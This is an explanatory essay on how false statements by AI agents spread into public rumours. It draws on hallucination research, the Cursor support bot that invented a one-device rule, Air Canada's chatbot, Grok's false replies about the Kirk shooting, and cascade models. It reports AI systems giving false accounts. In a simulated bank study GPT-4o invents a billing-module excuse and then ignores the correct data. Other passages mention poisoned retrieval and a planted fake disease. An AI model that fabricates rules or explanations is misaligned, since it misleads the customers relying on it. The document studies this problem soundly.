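# How one false statement by an AI agent spreads through online communities and becomes public belief

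## How a machine's false statement becomes a public rumour

Companies and websites increasingly let AI agents reply to people directly, for example in support emails or public threads. An AI agent is software built on a language model that answers or acts for someone with little human review. Some of what these agents produce is false, and most of those errors go no further than one conversation. Occasionally somebody posts the false answer, other people believe it, and some of them act on it before a correction arrives. This happened in April 2025, when a support bot for the code editor Cursor invented a login rule and subscribers cancelled over it.

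Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A plainer word is fabrication, meaning a false statement that a model presents as fact without anyone intending to deceive. People may pass these statements on as news because they sound plausible.

### Why language models fabricate

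A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show why this leads to falsehoods even when every sentence in the training text is true. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model learns them, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. If the birthday is missing from the text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, yet it is likely to produce a date because one normally follows the words "was born on".

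Their theorem implies that a model fresh from this first stage of training should fabricate arbitrary facts of this sort at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, explains the connection using an old estimate by Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear only once in a sample indicates how much the sample has missed.

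Later training removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest largely to how developers score their models. Most leading tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing always gives the better expected score. If each error lost L points, guessing would be better only when the chance of being right exceeded L/(1+L), which is 75% for a penalty of three. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gets over three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during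 training often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, which also encourages guessing. Errors therefore tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where "sometime in autumn" would have been safer.

Researchers disagree about whether fabrication is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could hold a fixed list of questions and answers and output "I don't know" to everything else. They can both be right, because such a system avoids fabrication by declining to answer. Current measurements fit this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, about 4%. LFM3-1.7B ranks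 third at 8%, and this very small model can hardly owe its position to wide knowledge. A model with a low rate usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, but it may still know little.

### When the answer comes from a company

Language models are close to their worst on questions about a company's own rules, because a rule may appear on one help page or nowhere. Developers can reduce errors by letting the bot search the company's documents, but if a customer asks about a fault that no document explains, the search finds nothing relevant and the honest reply is "I don't know".

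Some bots have instructions that make that reply hard to give. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo tested this in a simulated bank in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026). GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the staff under rules that blocked the customer's main request, while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers removed the agent's honest options one at a time. While the agent could still redirect the customer, drop its persona or disclose what it had, it fabricated nothing in 360 turns. After the researchers removed the billing data and forbade it to break character, it blamed a delay on a slow hand-off to a "billing module", although its instructions described only a records screen with a loading symbol. Fabrications appeared in six of eight long sessions.

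The researchers call this behaviour spontaneous, which seems too strong. Their pressure levels build on one another, and by that point the instructions had already permitted plausible explanations and hinted at evasive ones. The more useful result is that at the low levels, where the model had an honest option, it took it. The researchers also gave the agent the correct data partway through some conversations, but after several fabrications it ignored them. These were single trials on one model, but if deployed bots behave the same way, a customer cannot check a bot's claim by asking it again.

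The answer also carries the company's authority. It arrives through the official support channel under the company's name, so a customer has little reason to treat it differently from a letter from the company. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), simulated customers treat any clear promise by the service agent as a company commitment. Invented rules are a familiar problem, and *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) includes them in its checklist of errors, along with invented processes and timelines. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) cites Air Canada's chatbot, which misled a customer about bereavement fares, with legal consequences for the airline.

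### What makes a statement a rumour

Scholars use the word "rumour" more neutrally than in everyday speech, where it means a doubtful story. To them it is an unverified claim, true or false, that people pass on while trying to make sense of an uncertain situation. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, define rumours as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation" that arise in ambiguous or threatening situations and help people understand them and manage the risk. They mention the guesses that circulated in Hiroshima in the week after the bomb. One was that the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine petrol mist. Another, that the energy came from splitting small particles, was correct but still a rumour, because the people repeating it had no secure evidence.

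Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two psychologists who studied wartime rumours in the 1940s, proposed the formula R ∼ i × a, in which the amount of rumour (R) varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned (i) times the ambiguity of the evidence (a). Because the two are multiplied, a trivial mystery produces no rumour, and neither does an important matter on which everyone has clear information. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in his encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, accepts that these are the right variables but points out that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship. He argues that when people want more news than official channels provide, they get it from one another. He cites a housing project where a rumour spread that a worker setting up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard it, compared with 28% of the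 others.

An unexplained software fault is both important and ambiguous before any bot is involved, because it interrupts work that people are paying to do and nobody has told them why. A bot's confident, official-sounding explanation makes the fault less ambiguous to the customer who receives it. But it makes the matter more important to people who read about it later, because one customer's glitch now seems to be a rule that applies to them too. The company's public pages don't mention the rule, which gives readers something else to discuss.

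Under Shibutani's definition, a rumour is a report that authoritative sources have not confirmed, so the term is hard to apply here, where the report seems to come from the authority. DiFonzo and Bordia instead judge a report by how secure its evidence is, which fits this case better. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported killings and chaos in New Orleans on the word of the mayor and the police chief, whose statements later proved unsubstantiated. DiFonzo and Bordia count those reports as rumours that people passed along as fact. A support bot's fabrication is the same kind of rumour.

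People also supply their own evidence for a rumour. In 1954 residents of Bellingham, Washington, noticed small pits in their car windshields, and some blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Drivers in nearby towns then checked their own windshields and found pits too, and within a week the reports had reached the Seattle area, 145 kilometres away. *Rumors Have Rules* (2024), an article in American Scientist, explains that the drivers were seeing dings they had previously overlooked. Similarly, users who read that a company is logging people out on purpose can start to notice their own logouts and count them as evidence, although logouts fit almost any explanation. This supports *How idle is idle talk*, a review of a century of rumour research, which challenges the classic view by arguing that the people discussing a rumour often develop the ambiguity around it themselves.

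### From statement to correction

Such an episode has six stages: statement, capture, first post, uptake, action and correction. In the first stage, the AI agent makes the false statement in a private chat or a public reply. Someone then captures it in a form that can be shared, usually a screenshot or copied text. The copy tends to lose part of the statement's provenance, the record of who or what made it, when, and in answer to what. For example, a cropped support email may show the company's name but not that a program wrote it. In the first post, someone shares the copy with a community, often adding an interpretation.

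Uptake is the stage in which other people repeat the claim or come to accept it. It involves two processes, both called "cascades". One is the reshare cascade, the tree formed as people share a post and others reshare it from them. If Mia sends a photo of a road-closure sign to her street's chat group, two neighbours forward it to other groups, and five people forward it from there, the tree has a root, two branches and five twigs. You can't tell from its shape whether anyone believed the road was closed. The reproduction number is the average number of new shares that each share causes. Sharing can grow without limit if this number stays above 1, and dies out if it stays below 1.

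An informational cascade occurs when people, one after another, set aside their own evidence and follow what earlier people did or said. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains it with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who choose in turn. They might be choosing between two cafés, for example. Ann and Bob have each gone into the one on the left. Carol has heard slightly better things about the one on the right, but their two choices outweigh her one tip, so she goes left. She would have gone left whatever she had heard, so the next person sees three customers but learns nothing from Carol's choice. This example involves no sharing, and a reshare cascade can happen without any deference if every sharer adds "is this real?". The two kinds of cascade often overlap online because reshares and upvotes are visible, and many readers rely on social proof, meaning they take other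 people's visible approval as a sign that a claim is true.

Action means doing something because of the claim, such as cancelling a subscription. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does, and it varies from person to person. A customer with a threshold of zero cancels on reading the first post, while one with a threshold of ten waits until ten others have cancelled. Shibutani observes that seeing others act on a rumour makes it more credible, so action also increases uptake.

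A correction is any message or mark telling people that a claim is false, such as a company's denial, a platform's label or a fact-check. Another form is Community Notes, the system on X in which users write notes on posts and a note appears once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Corrections can come at any point after the false statement, even before anyone has acted on it. A false claim can keep affecting people's reasoning after they accept the correction, an effect psychologists call continued influence.

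### Seeing, sharing, believing and acting

The rumour literature gives several reasons not to treat these four as successive steps or to count every share as a sign of belief. Shibutani describes bored groups who pass on reports for entertainment, label them as rumours and do not believe them. Someone who passes on a story can always claim to be only repeating it, which makes it less risky to share something doubtful. People can also believe a report without acting on it straight away. In disasters, many wait until the last possible moment before they move.

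People can also act on a rumour without believing it. DiFonzo and Bordia describe people using rumours to work out what is true and how to act in case a rumour is true. Someone who hears that a dam is about to burst may leave town even if they think the story is probably false, because staying would be too dangerous if it were true. A subscriber who cancels before the next payment date may be reasoning in the same way.

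Platforms record sharing in great detail but hardly record belief at all. A claim with 10,000 reshares may have had few believers, if most sharers were mocking it, while one with 50 reshares may have convinced thousands of readers who never shared it. Cancellations would be better evidence of harm, but companies hold those records and seldom publish them.

### Where deliberate deception begins

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone seeds or spreads to deceive people. A person who has a chatbot write propaganda is producing disinformation, and so is someone who plants false pages for AI systems to find and repeat, a method researchers call poisoned retrieval. Neither example is a fabrication, because a person meant the falsehood to mislead.

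Some cases are hard to classify as error or deception. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which places a generated summary above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao reasonably treats this as a hallucination, since the story was satire and Google did not intend to mislead anyone. An error can also turn into deception as it spreads. The first person to post a bot's invented rule may sincerely believe it, while a later one may know about the correction and post the rule anyway to hurt the company.

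Outsiders can rarely tell the intent behind a claim, especially in the first hours. This is one reason University of Washington researchers who study false claims about elections returned to the word "rumour". They had found "misinformation" and "disinformation" cumbersome and sometimes inaccurate, while calling a claim a rumour let them start work before they knew whether it was true or why people were spreading it.

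### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports show which events happened and in what order, but they give little evidence of how often such chains occur, because fabrications that nobody noticed go unreported. Mathematical models can show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a pattern, such as a sudden jump in cancellations, but not that those rules were at work. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, warn that many different parameter settings can reproduce the same observed pattern. Platform data give the size and timing of real cascades, but a pattern from one site may not hold on another, and a post may spread fast because of its topic, its author or the ranking algorithm. *Social Physics* lists both problems, platform dependence and weak causal identification, among the limits of the field.

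Experiments are the best way to find out what causes belief, since researchers can show randomly chosen people the same claim with and without a given feature. But the results may not hold outside the experimental setting. In the classic rumour experiments, one person described a picture to a second, who repeated the account to a third, and the reports consistently became shorter and less accurate. Yet when the sociologist Theodore Caplow studied rumours among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, he found that many became more accurate as they spread. The rumours mattered to the soldiers, so they tried to check what they heard and dropped details that officials denied.

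## Recorded cases, from the Cursor support bot onward

The Cursor episode has an unusually full public record, from the support bot's private reply to the company's denial. Cursor is an editor with a built-in AI assistant, and its maker, the startup Anysphere, had reached $100 million in annual revenue by then, according to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*. The rule the bot stated had some truth in it, and evidence of cancellations is hard to find, although people usually say that the bot invented the rule and customers cancelled.

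### A bug that looked like a rule

In the spring of 2025, Cursor began logging people out when they moved from one computer to another. On the company's forum, in *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a user with two or three machines asked whether anyone else had the problem, and several people said they did.

Some users worked out what was going wrong. Each login opens a session, the server's record that this copy of the program may use the account. One user in the same thread found that version 0.48.7 opened one session per login, as it should, while version 0.48.9 opened more than ten, and the extra ones made the older ones expire. *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In* described the same thing in the account settings after an ordinary login on a Windows machine. Another post in the first thread reported that someone with two Cursor windows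 open on one machine could keep only one of them logged in, which a limit on devices can't explain.

A customer who posts as BrokenToasterOven had written to Cursor's support address about the logouts. "Sam", an AI agent that Cursor had not identified to customers as AI, replied that Cursor was made for "one device per subscription as a core security feature". In Goldman's account, Sam also called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

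Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, later wrote that it had "no such policy", but it did have something close to one. Someone who was apparently a member of staff, writing as "we" in the forum thread, said that customers could use Cursor on only one machine at a time, called the logouts an unintended side effect of recent changes, and promised a fix within 24 hours. A reply in *Clarification on Device Usage Limits for Cursor Pro Account* allowed two or three devices but warned that using them simultaneously "isn't currently working" and might get the account restricted. Another, in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, warned that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log one device out.

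Truell's denial mentioned a recent change to session security, so the security change and the limit on simultaneous use in Sam's answer were both real. The false parts were the change from "one at a time" to "one per subscription" and the idea that Cursor was logging people out on purpose. Nobody outside the company has shown whether the bot had access to those forum replies, but a customer who checked Sam's answer on the forum could easily have come away more convinced.

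Sam's rule was plainly false, but Truell's correction left the true rule a little unclear. He told customers they were "free to use Cursor on multiple machines" but didn't say whether they could run it on two at once.

### Three hours on Reddit

BrokenToasterOven quoted the email in a Reddit post. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) collected the reactions. Customers called the policy "asinine" and "dumb", and many said they were cancelling. One, who ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions, promised to cancel that day. BrokenToasterOven was also leaving and advised everyone else to do the same.

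Readers had noticed the logouts themselves, which seemed to confirm the rule. The true cause was a fault in two particular releases, but a reader had to compare version numbers to tell the two explanations apart.

Similar complaints appear on Cursor's forum. "What's with this rule?" one user asked, and another objected that the company had not mentioned the restriction at purchase. A third found the policy understandable, since many people share accounts. Some of these posts may be older than Sam's email. If so, those users came up with a rule without the bot, as Shibutani's account of rumour would predict. Other users, who counted their sessions, got much closer to the cause than the support bot did.

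Truell replied in the Reddit thread about three hours after the post. He denied the policy, blamed "a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating whether its security change had caused the logouts. He also refunded the customer, and Cursor began to label AI-written support replies. Moderators locked and removed the thread, which hid both the false policy and Truell's denial, so readers who had seen only the early comments could not go back and find his reply.

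Reporters disagree about whether three hours was slow. Fisher stresses that the story was already on its way to going viral by then, and Goldman writes that Truell "finally" posted, while eWeek reports that he stepped in "quickly". The number of people who read the thread before he replied and never returned to it matters more, but that number isn't public.

### How many people cancelled

Nobody has published a count of the cancelled subscriptions. Fisher, who quotes the angry posts at length, concludes that there is "no telling" how many subscriptions Cursor lost over the episode. eWeek reports that some users "threatened" to cancel. Goldman's opening paragraph describes "a wave of cancellations", but her article later refers to "reports of" users cancelling. Cursor did not answer her request for comment.

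Goldman names one customer, Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare startup, who stopped using the product because an error in its coding agent persisted and support kept sending her the same canned reply. Warrick did not mention the login rule.

By early May, the cancellations were being reported without the earlier doubt. *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a New York Times story carried by The Star, states that some customers cancelled their accounts. The reporters may have confirmed this with customers, but none of the earlier reports had. The closest thing to a documented cancellation is the one customer Truell refunded.

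Other details grew in the same direction. Fisher and eWeek describe one user who received Sam's email, while The Star says the bot alerted "several customers". eWeek turned Truell's one refund into refunds for "affected users". Goldman's article, quoting an executive's reminder about Air Canada's chatbot, says it misled "customers", though the case that made the chatbot famous concerned one man. These changes are small, and The Star's may be right. But the true story of a false rumour evidently picks up exaggerations as people retell it, as rumours do.

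Revenue figures can't show how many subscribers cancelled, because Anysphere was growing fast enough to hide several thousand cancellations. The Information reported that it had $500 million in annual recurring revenue by the middle of 2025, about five times the figure Goldman gives for April. At the $20 a month that Cursor charged for its Pro plan, losing a thousand subscribers would have cost $240,000 a year, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of the April figure.

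Even a complete list of cancellations would mix people with different reasons for leaving. Some forum users were thinking of switching because of the logouts themselves. Others believed the rule was real and refused to accept it. A third group may have left after the correction because they were angry at the company. The Star reports that some customers got angrier once they learned what had happened, and Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote on LinkedIn that "users hate being tricked by a machine posing as a human". Only the second group acted on a false belief. Cursor could roughly separate the groups by comparing cancellation times with the time of Truell's reply, but it has not released those figures.

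### The rule and the story of the error

The episode also reached Hacker News, a site where programmers and startup founders vote on links and discuss them. The post there received 1,511 points and 634 comments. It already described the policy as invented, so its readers learned about the policy and found out it was false at the same time. So did readers of Fortune, the New York Times and the trade press.

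Judging by the available traces, the false rule circulated mainly in one Reddit thread, for about three hours before anyone from the company denied it, while the technology press covered the error for weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the number of people who read the thread is unknown, and some people who skimmed a headline may have remembered only that Cursor limits devices. Still, 634 comments under a post announcing the error are poor evidence that the false rule itself went viral, and writers who cite the case often confuse the spread of the rule with the spread of the story about the error.

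The correction probably spread so far because the rule mattered to Cursor subscribers who use several machines and the error interested anyone with an opinion about AI. The irony probably helped too. One Hacker News commenter, quoted by eWeek, enjoyed seeing a hallucination hurt a company that would gain if people stopped worrying about hallucinations. A correction to a dull fabrication at a less fashionable company would probably not spread nearly as far.

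Some of the harm to Cursor came from customers who believed something false, but much of it, perhaps most, came from people who correctly believed that the company had let an unlabelled bot answer its customers and that the bot had made up a rule. A faster denial would have reduced the first kind of harm but done little about the second.

### The same error without a crowd

Air Canada's chatbot made a similar mistake with different results. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to travel after his grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Fisher puts the cost at over $1,600, compared with about $760 at the bereavement rate.

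Moffatt kept a screenshot of the conversation. An Air Canada employee conceded in February 2023 that the bot's words had been misleading, but the airline would not pay him the difference. He took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and awarded him compensation. *AI Gone Wild*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Manatt, advises companies to assume that a chatbot's advice will probably bind them even if it is inaccurate.

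Here too a company's bot stated a false rule in the company's name, and the customer had good reason to believe it and spent money because of it. Yet no rumour followed. The obvious difference is that Moffatt's problem was his alone, so he had no other affected customers to compare notes with. The Cursor bug struck many customers at once, and they already had places to talk to one another. I suspect that this shared trouble did more than the bot's wording to make the error public, though two cases are far too few to establish it.

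New York City's MyCity chatbot is another reason to doubt that an official source is enough to make a false statement spread. Fisher notes that the chatbot drew criticism for misrepresenting local policies and giving small businesses advice that would have led them to break the law, but does not report business owners passing the advice along to one another.

In 2026 Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot owned by ByteDance, invented a flight refund. A traveller who relies on Doubao has a weaker claim against the airline than Moffatt had, because the airline never made the promise.

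### When the bot speaks in public

After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025, two AI agents that reply to users on X posted false statements about the shooting. Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrote some replies as if Kirk had survived and named the wrong man as the suspect in others. Perplexity's reply bot described the shooting as hypothetical.

These replies were already public, so nobody had to take a screenshot for them to spread. Millions of people already wanted to know what had happened and officials had released little, so both of Allport and Postman's conditions for rumour were present. At Cursor, the bot's statement drew the crowd, but on X people were posting the same falsehoods without any help from bots, which makes the bots' contribution harder to isolate. Grok's measured accuracy and reach are a better guide to its effect than these few replies.

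Cursor could refund the customer who was given an invented login rule, but a man wrongly named as a killer has no similar remedy once strangers believe it. The authorities did not announce the real suspect until 12 September.

In other cases, the falsehood starts with people. In June 2026, the AI of the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated a Reddit joke that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Redditors could recognise the joke from its context, but the AI's answer left that context out, as a cropped screenshot does. The falsehood spread in the opposite direction from the Cursor case, in which an AI's statement went to Reddit.

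"Bixonimania" is a nonexistent disease that researchers deliberately planted online to see whether AI systems would pick it up. Chatbots went on to describe it as real. The chatbots did not fabricate the disease, but the way it began makes the case useful for examining a problem that the other cases share.

Three of the episodes have records full enough to compare at each stage:

| | Cursor, 2025 | Air Canada, 2022–24 | Kirk shooting, 2025 |
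|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Support bot signing as "Sam" | Chatbot on the airline's website | Grok and Perplexity's reply bot on X |
| Form of capture | Email quoted in a Reddit post | Screenshot, kept as evidence | None needed; the replies were public |
| Who amplified it | Reddit users, then Hacker News and the press, which reported it as an error | Nobody at the time; the press after the ruling | X users already following the news |
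| Action taken | Announced cancellations, number unknown; one refund | One customer bought full-price tickets | Users circulated a wrong suspect's name |
| Who corrected it, and how fast | A co-founder, in about three hours | An employee, after about three months; a tribunal, after about fifteen | Officials named the suspect after two days |

In the table, the claim that was corrected most slowly also spread the least, but the delay can't explain that. Air Canada had no public rumour to answer and so no pressure to hurry, while Truell was facing an angry thread. Companies probably correct a claim faster when it is spreading faster, and anyone who compares cases like these without allowing for that might conclude that quick corrections make rumours grow.

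### Why the cases give no rate

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the Cursor case as *Incident 1039*. Researchers use such catalogues to count and classify failures. The entry is based on Goldman's article, the New York Times story and a summary of the Times story by the news site Newser. It dates the incident to 19 April 2025, the day Fortune published Goldman's article, which was several days after the Reddit post.

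That is partly by design, because an ordinary entry in the database must first have been reported elsewhere, though "variants" of a known incident are accepted without outside reports. A fabricated rule can't get in on its own if the one customer who saw it believed and obeyed it without telling anyone, or recognised it as nonsense and ignored it.

The number of cases that reach the press is not enough to estimate how often support bots invent company rules. Suppose the press reports ten cases in a year. The bots could have invented ten thousand rules, with one in a thousand becoming news, or ten million, with one in a million becoming news. The first would be a minor nuisance, but the second would mean a very large number of misled customers whom nobody hears about.

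Selection also distorts comparisons between cases. In the reported cases, the bot usually spoke for a company, but this does not show that an official voice helps a false statement spread. If the bot spoke for a company in nine in ten reported cases and in nine in ten unreported ones, the voice made no difference. Testing its effect would require comparing the reported cases with fabrications that did not spread, and those leave no record.

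A chatbot failure can also make news without spreading a false belief. Fisher's list of chatbot embarrassments includes a Virgin Money bot that told off a customer for using the word "virgin", and a bot at the delivery firm DPD that a frustrated customer talked into swearing and writing a poem about how terrible the company was. Both stories spread widely because they were funny, but neither persuaded anyone of anything false. A count of viral chatbot failures would include both and leave out most of the customers whom a bot misinformed without attracting attention.

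The planted disease avoids part of this problem. The researchers made up the falsehood themselves, so they knew when it began, and they could have reported a null result if no chatbot had repeated it. But the experiment can measure only how AI systems take up a falsehood that people invented. To study falsehoods that an AI invents, researchers could take a random sample of a support bot's conversations, count the invented rules, and find out which customers acted on them or posted them. They would need the cooperation of the companies that run the bots, because only those companies have the logs.

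## Mathematical models of how one false statement spreads

Mathematical models can show, even without company logs, how much the outcome can change with a small difference in the share of viewers who pass a claim on, in how much readers trust its source, or in one customer's patience. Four simple models cover the stages between the first post and the cancellations. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a named study measured them.

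### How one share causes others

The simplest model of a reshare cascade is the branching process. Each share reaches some viewers, each viewer shares with some small chance, and every new share then works in the same way. The reproduction number R is the number of viewers per share times the chance that a viewer shares. (It has nothing to do with the R in Allport and Postman's formula.)

Suppose each share of a screenshot of a bot's invented rule reaches 150 viewers, and 0.4% of them share it. Then R, the average number of new shares each share causes, is 0.6. The first post causes an average of 0.6 shares, those cause 0.36, and so on, and the series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 shares including the first post. If 0.8% of viewers share it, R is 1.2 and the series has no finite sum.

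A claim may disappear even if each share leads to an average of 1.2 more (an R of 1.2). It dies out only if every share it causes also starts a chain that dies out, so the chance of dying out, q, appears on both sides of its equation. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (Gomez, Junior and Rodriguez, 2023) gives the general form. If the number of shares per share follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for many small independent chances, the equation is q = e^(−1.2(1 − q)). Its solution is about 0.69, so the claim has a 69% chance of dying out and a 31% chance of unlimited growth. A fabrication nobody has heard of may therefore have been just as catchy as one that made the news. If a support bot gives several customers the same false answer and three of them post it separately, the chance that at least one post takes off is 68%.

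R is an average, so claims with the same R can have very different chances of spreading. If one share in a hundred comes from a large account and causes 120 more, while the other 99 cause none, R is still 1.2, but the chance of unlimited growth falls from 31% to about 0.3%. The claim's spread then depends almost entirely on whether a large account picks it up early.

*Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) tested the model on two sets of retweets, one about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and the other of links posted in October 2010. After the first generation, each retweet directly caused 0.46 more on average in the referendum set and 0.90 in the link set. These averages stayed roughly constant from one generation to the next, as the model requires. A retweet therefore led to about 0.85 further retweets in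 total in the referendum set and nine in the link set. The link figure is probably too high for links in general, because the sampling favoured popular ones.

The researchers got a better fit when they assumed that people who follow many accounts are less likely to retweet any given post. So the 0.4% in the example depends on how many accounts readers follow as well as on the false statement itself. The same screenshot would have a lower R among people who follow many accounts, unless those people also had enough additional followers to make up for it.

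The model also gives the effect of delaying a correction. If shares double every hour, a correction that arrives after seven hours faces 2⁷, or 128, times as many shares as one that arrives at the start. After three hours, roughly the time Cursor took, the factor is eight. Shares can double hourly even with R at only 1.2, if a new generation of shares appears about every 16 minutes.

A correction rarely stops all sharing at once. Suppose it halves R, the average number of new shares each share directly causes, from 1.2 to 0.6. Each recent share then leads to an average of 1.5 more, directly or indirectly, so 128 recent shares lead to another 192. If a weaker correction lowers R only to 0.9 but arrives when there is just one recent share, an average of nine more follow. An early, weak correction can therefore limit the spread more than a late, strong one.

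In the "active" version of Gomez and colleagues' model, a sceptic declines to share the claim and also persuades the person who passed it on to stop. If people pass the claim to one contact at a time, and each contact believes it and starts sharing it with probability p, the first sceptic someone reaches stops them sharing. The expected number of new sharers per person is then at most p + p² + p³ + …, which exceeds 1 only if p is more than a half, however many contacts the person has. Without such interventions, a person with 150 contacts would recruit more than one new sharer on average if p were above about 0.7%.

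That difference is very large, but it mostly applies to private messages. A public post reaches many of its viewers before anyone can object, and most people who don't share it are uninterested rather than sceptical. The nearest public equivalent is a reply that gets the poster to delete the post.

The branching process suits the stage just after the first post, on X or in group chats. It fits Reddit poorly because readers there mostly upvote and comment, and the site's ranking decides how many people see the thread. It also assumes that every viewer is new, which stops being true once a claim has circulated within a community, and it doesn't model whether viewers believe the claim.

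### Following the readers ahead

The informational cascade models belief, or at least what people publicly conclude. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives a more extreme version of the earlier café example. Of 100 people choosing between restaurants A and B, 99 have a private tip that favours B, but the one with a tip for A chooses first. Because general opinion favours A by 51 to 49, that single choice sends everyone there. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out the same idea independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

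Suppose that readers of a thread decide, one after another, whether a login rule is real. Each has private evidence, such as a memory of the terms of sale, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Readers can see earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own private evidence.

Each reader's own evidence is wrong with probability 0.3. The first reader has nothing else to go on. The second reader also follows his own evidence, because the first verdict either agrees with it or cancels it out. The first two verdicts therefore reveal two pieces of evidence, which are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, and both right with probability 0.49. If they disagree, they cancel out and the third reader is in the same position as the first. If they agree, the third reader follows them even when her own evidence points the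 other way, and so does everyone after her. Such a cascade always starts eventually, after fewer than four readers on average, and the chance that it spreads the wrong verdict is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%.

This result depends on how people break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people toss a coin, and their formula then gives about a 25% chance of a wrong cascade. A single reader with no one to follow would be wrong 30% of the time, so under this rule a crowd of any size does only slightly better than one person.

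If a bot posts a false statement at the top of the thread and readers count it as one extra piece of evidence, the risk of a wrong cascade rises from 15.5% to about 41%. With probability 0.3, the first reader's own evidence is also wrong, which puts two pieces on the false side and starts a wrong cascade. With probability 0.7, her evidence is right and cancels the statement, so the risk returns to 15.5%. The total risk is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.155, or about 41%. If readers count the statement as two pieces, even the first one ignores her own evidence, and the wrong cascade starts at once.

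If a reader's own evidence is right 70% of the time, counting the statement as two pieces of such evidence amounts to believing that the source is right about 84% of the time. A cascade needs less trust than that, because a reader will follow the statement over her own contrary evidence if she thinks the statement is even slightly more reliable. Believing that the source is right 71% of the time is enough. Most customers probably trust an official support email more than that.

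*Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes how a public source that is slightly more accurate than people's own evidence can leave them worse off. Suppose a bot is right 71% of the time and its readers know this. They all follow it, so they are all wrong 29% of the time. Without the bot, the chance of a wrong cascade would be 15.5%. Readers do worse with the bot, even though it is no less accurate than they are, because once they all follow it, their choices don't reveal any of their own evidence.

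Even after 10,000 readers have agreed in one of these cascades, their agreement reflects only the evidence that started it, and rational readers know that. An opposing public message as strong as one reader's evidence cuts the claim's lead from two pieces of evidence to one. The next reader whose own evidence points against the claim then has equal evidence on both sides. She follows her own, which gives later readers new information. A company's denial should be much stronger than one reader's evidence, and if the bot's statement started the cascade, the denial also removes the original reason to believe the claim. In this model, a credible denial can reverse the opinion of a whole thread within a few comments.

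A few stubborn people can break a wrong cascade even without a denial. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) adds "revealers" to the model, who ignore the crowd and report what their own evidence suggests. If that evidence is right 70% of the time, 70% of revealers will disagree with a wrong cascade but only 30% with a right one, so later readers can tell the two apart by the amount of dissent. The share of revealers needed falls as the group grows. The paper's formula for large groups implies that the hundredth reader should be a revealer with about 24% probability and the thousandth with about 2.4%. The Cursor users who counted their own login sessions acted somewhat like revealers.

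The prediction that cascades break easily depends on people understanding how little evidence the agreement provides. Someone who treats every "I'm cancelling too" as separate evidence thinks hundreds of people have independently confirmed the claim, and one denial may not persuade them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* adds that conformity is much harder to break where people are penalized for disagreeing, as they may be on a site that hides downvoted comments. A customer who changes their mind about the rule may still not return.

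### Sharing the evidence itself

In the cascade model, a false belief can spread because readers see each other's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. If 101 readers all posted their evidence, most of it would be wrong less than once in 10,000 threads. A comment such as "I get logged out on version 0.48.9 but not on 0.48.7" is therefore far more useful than one that only says "cancelled".

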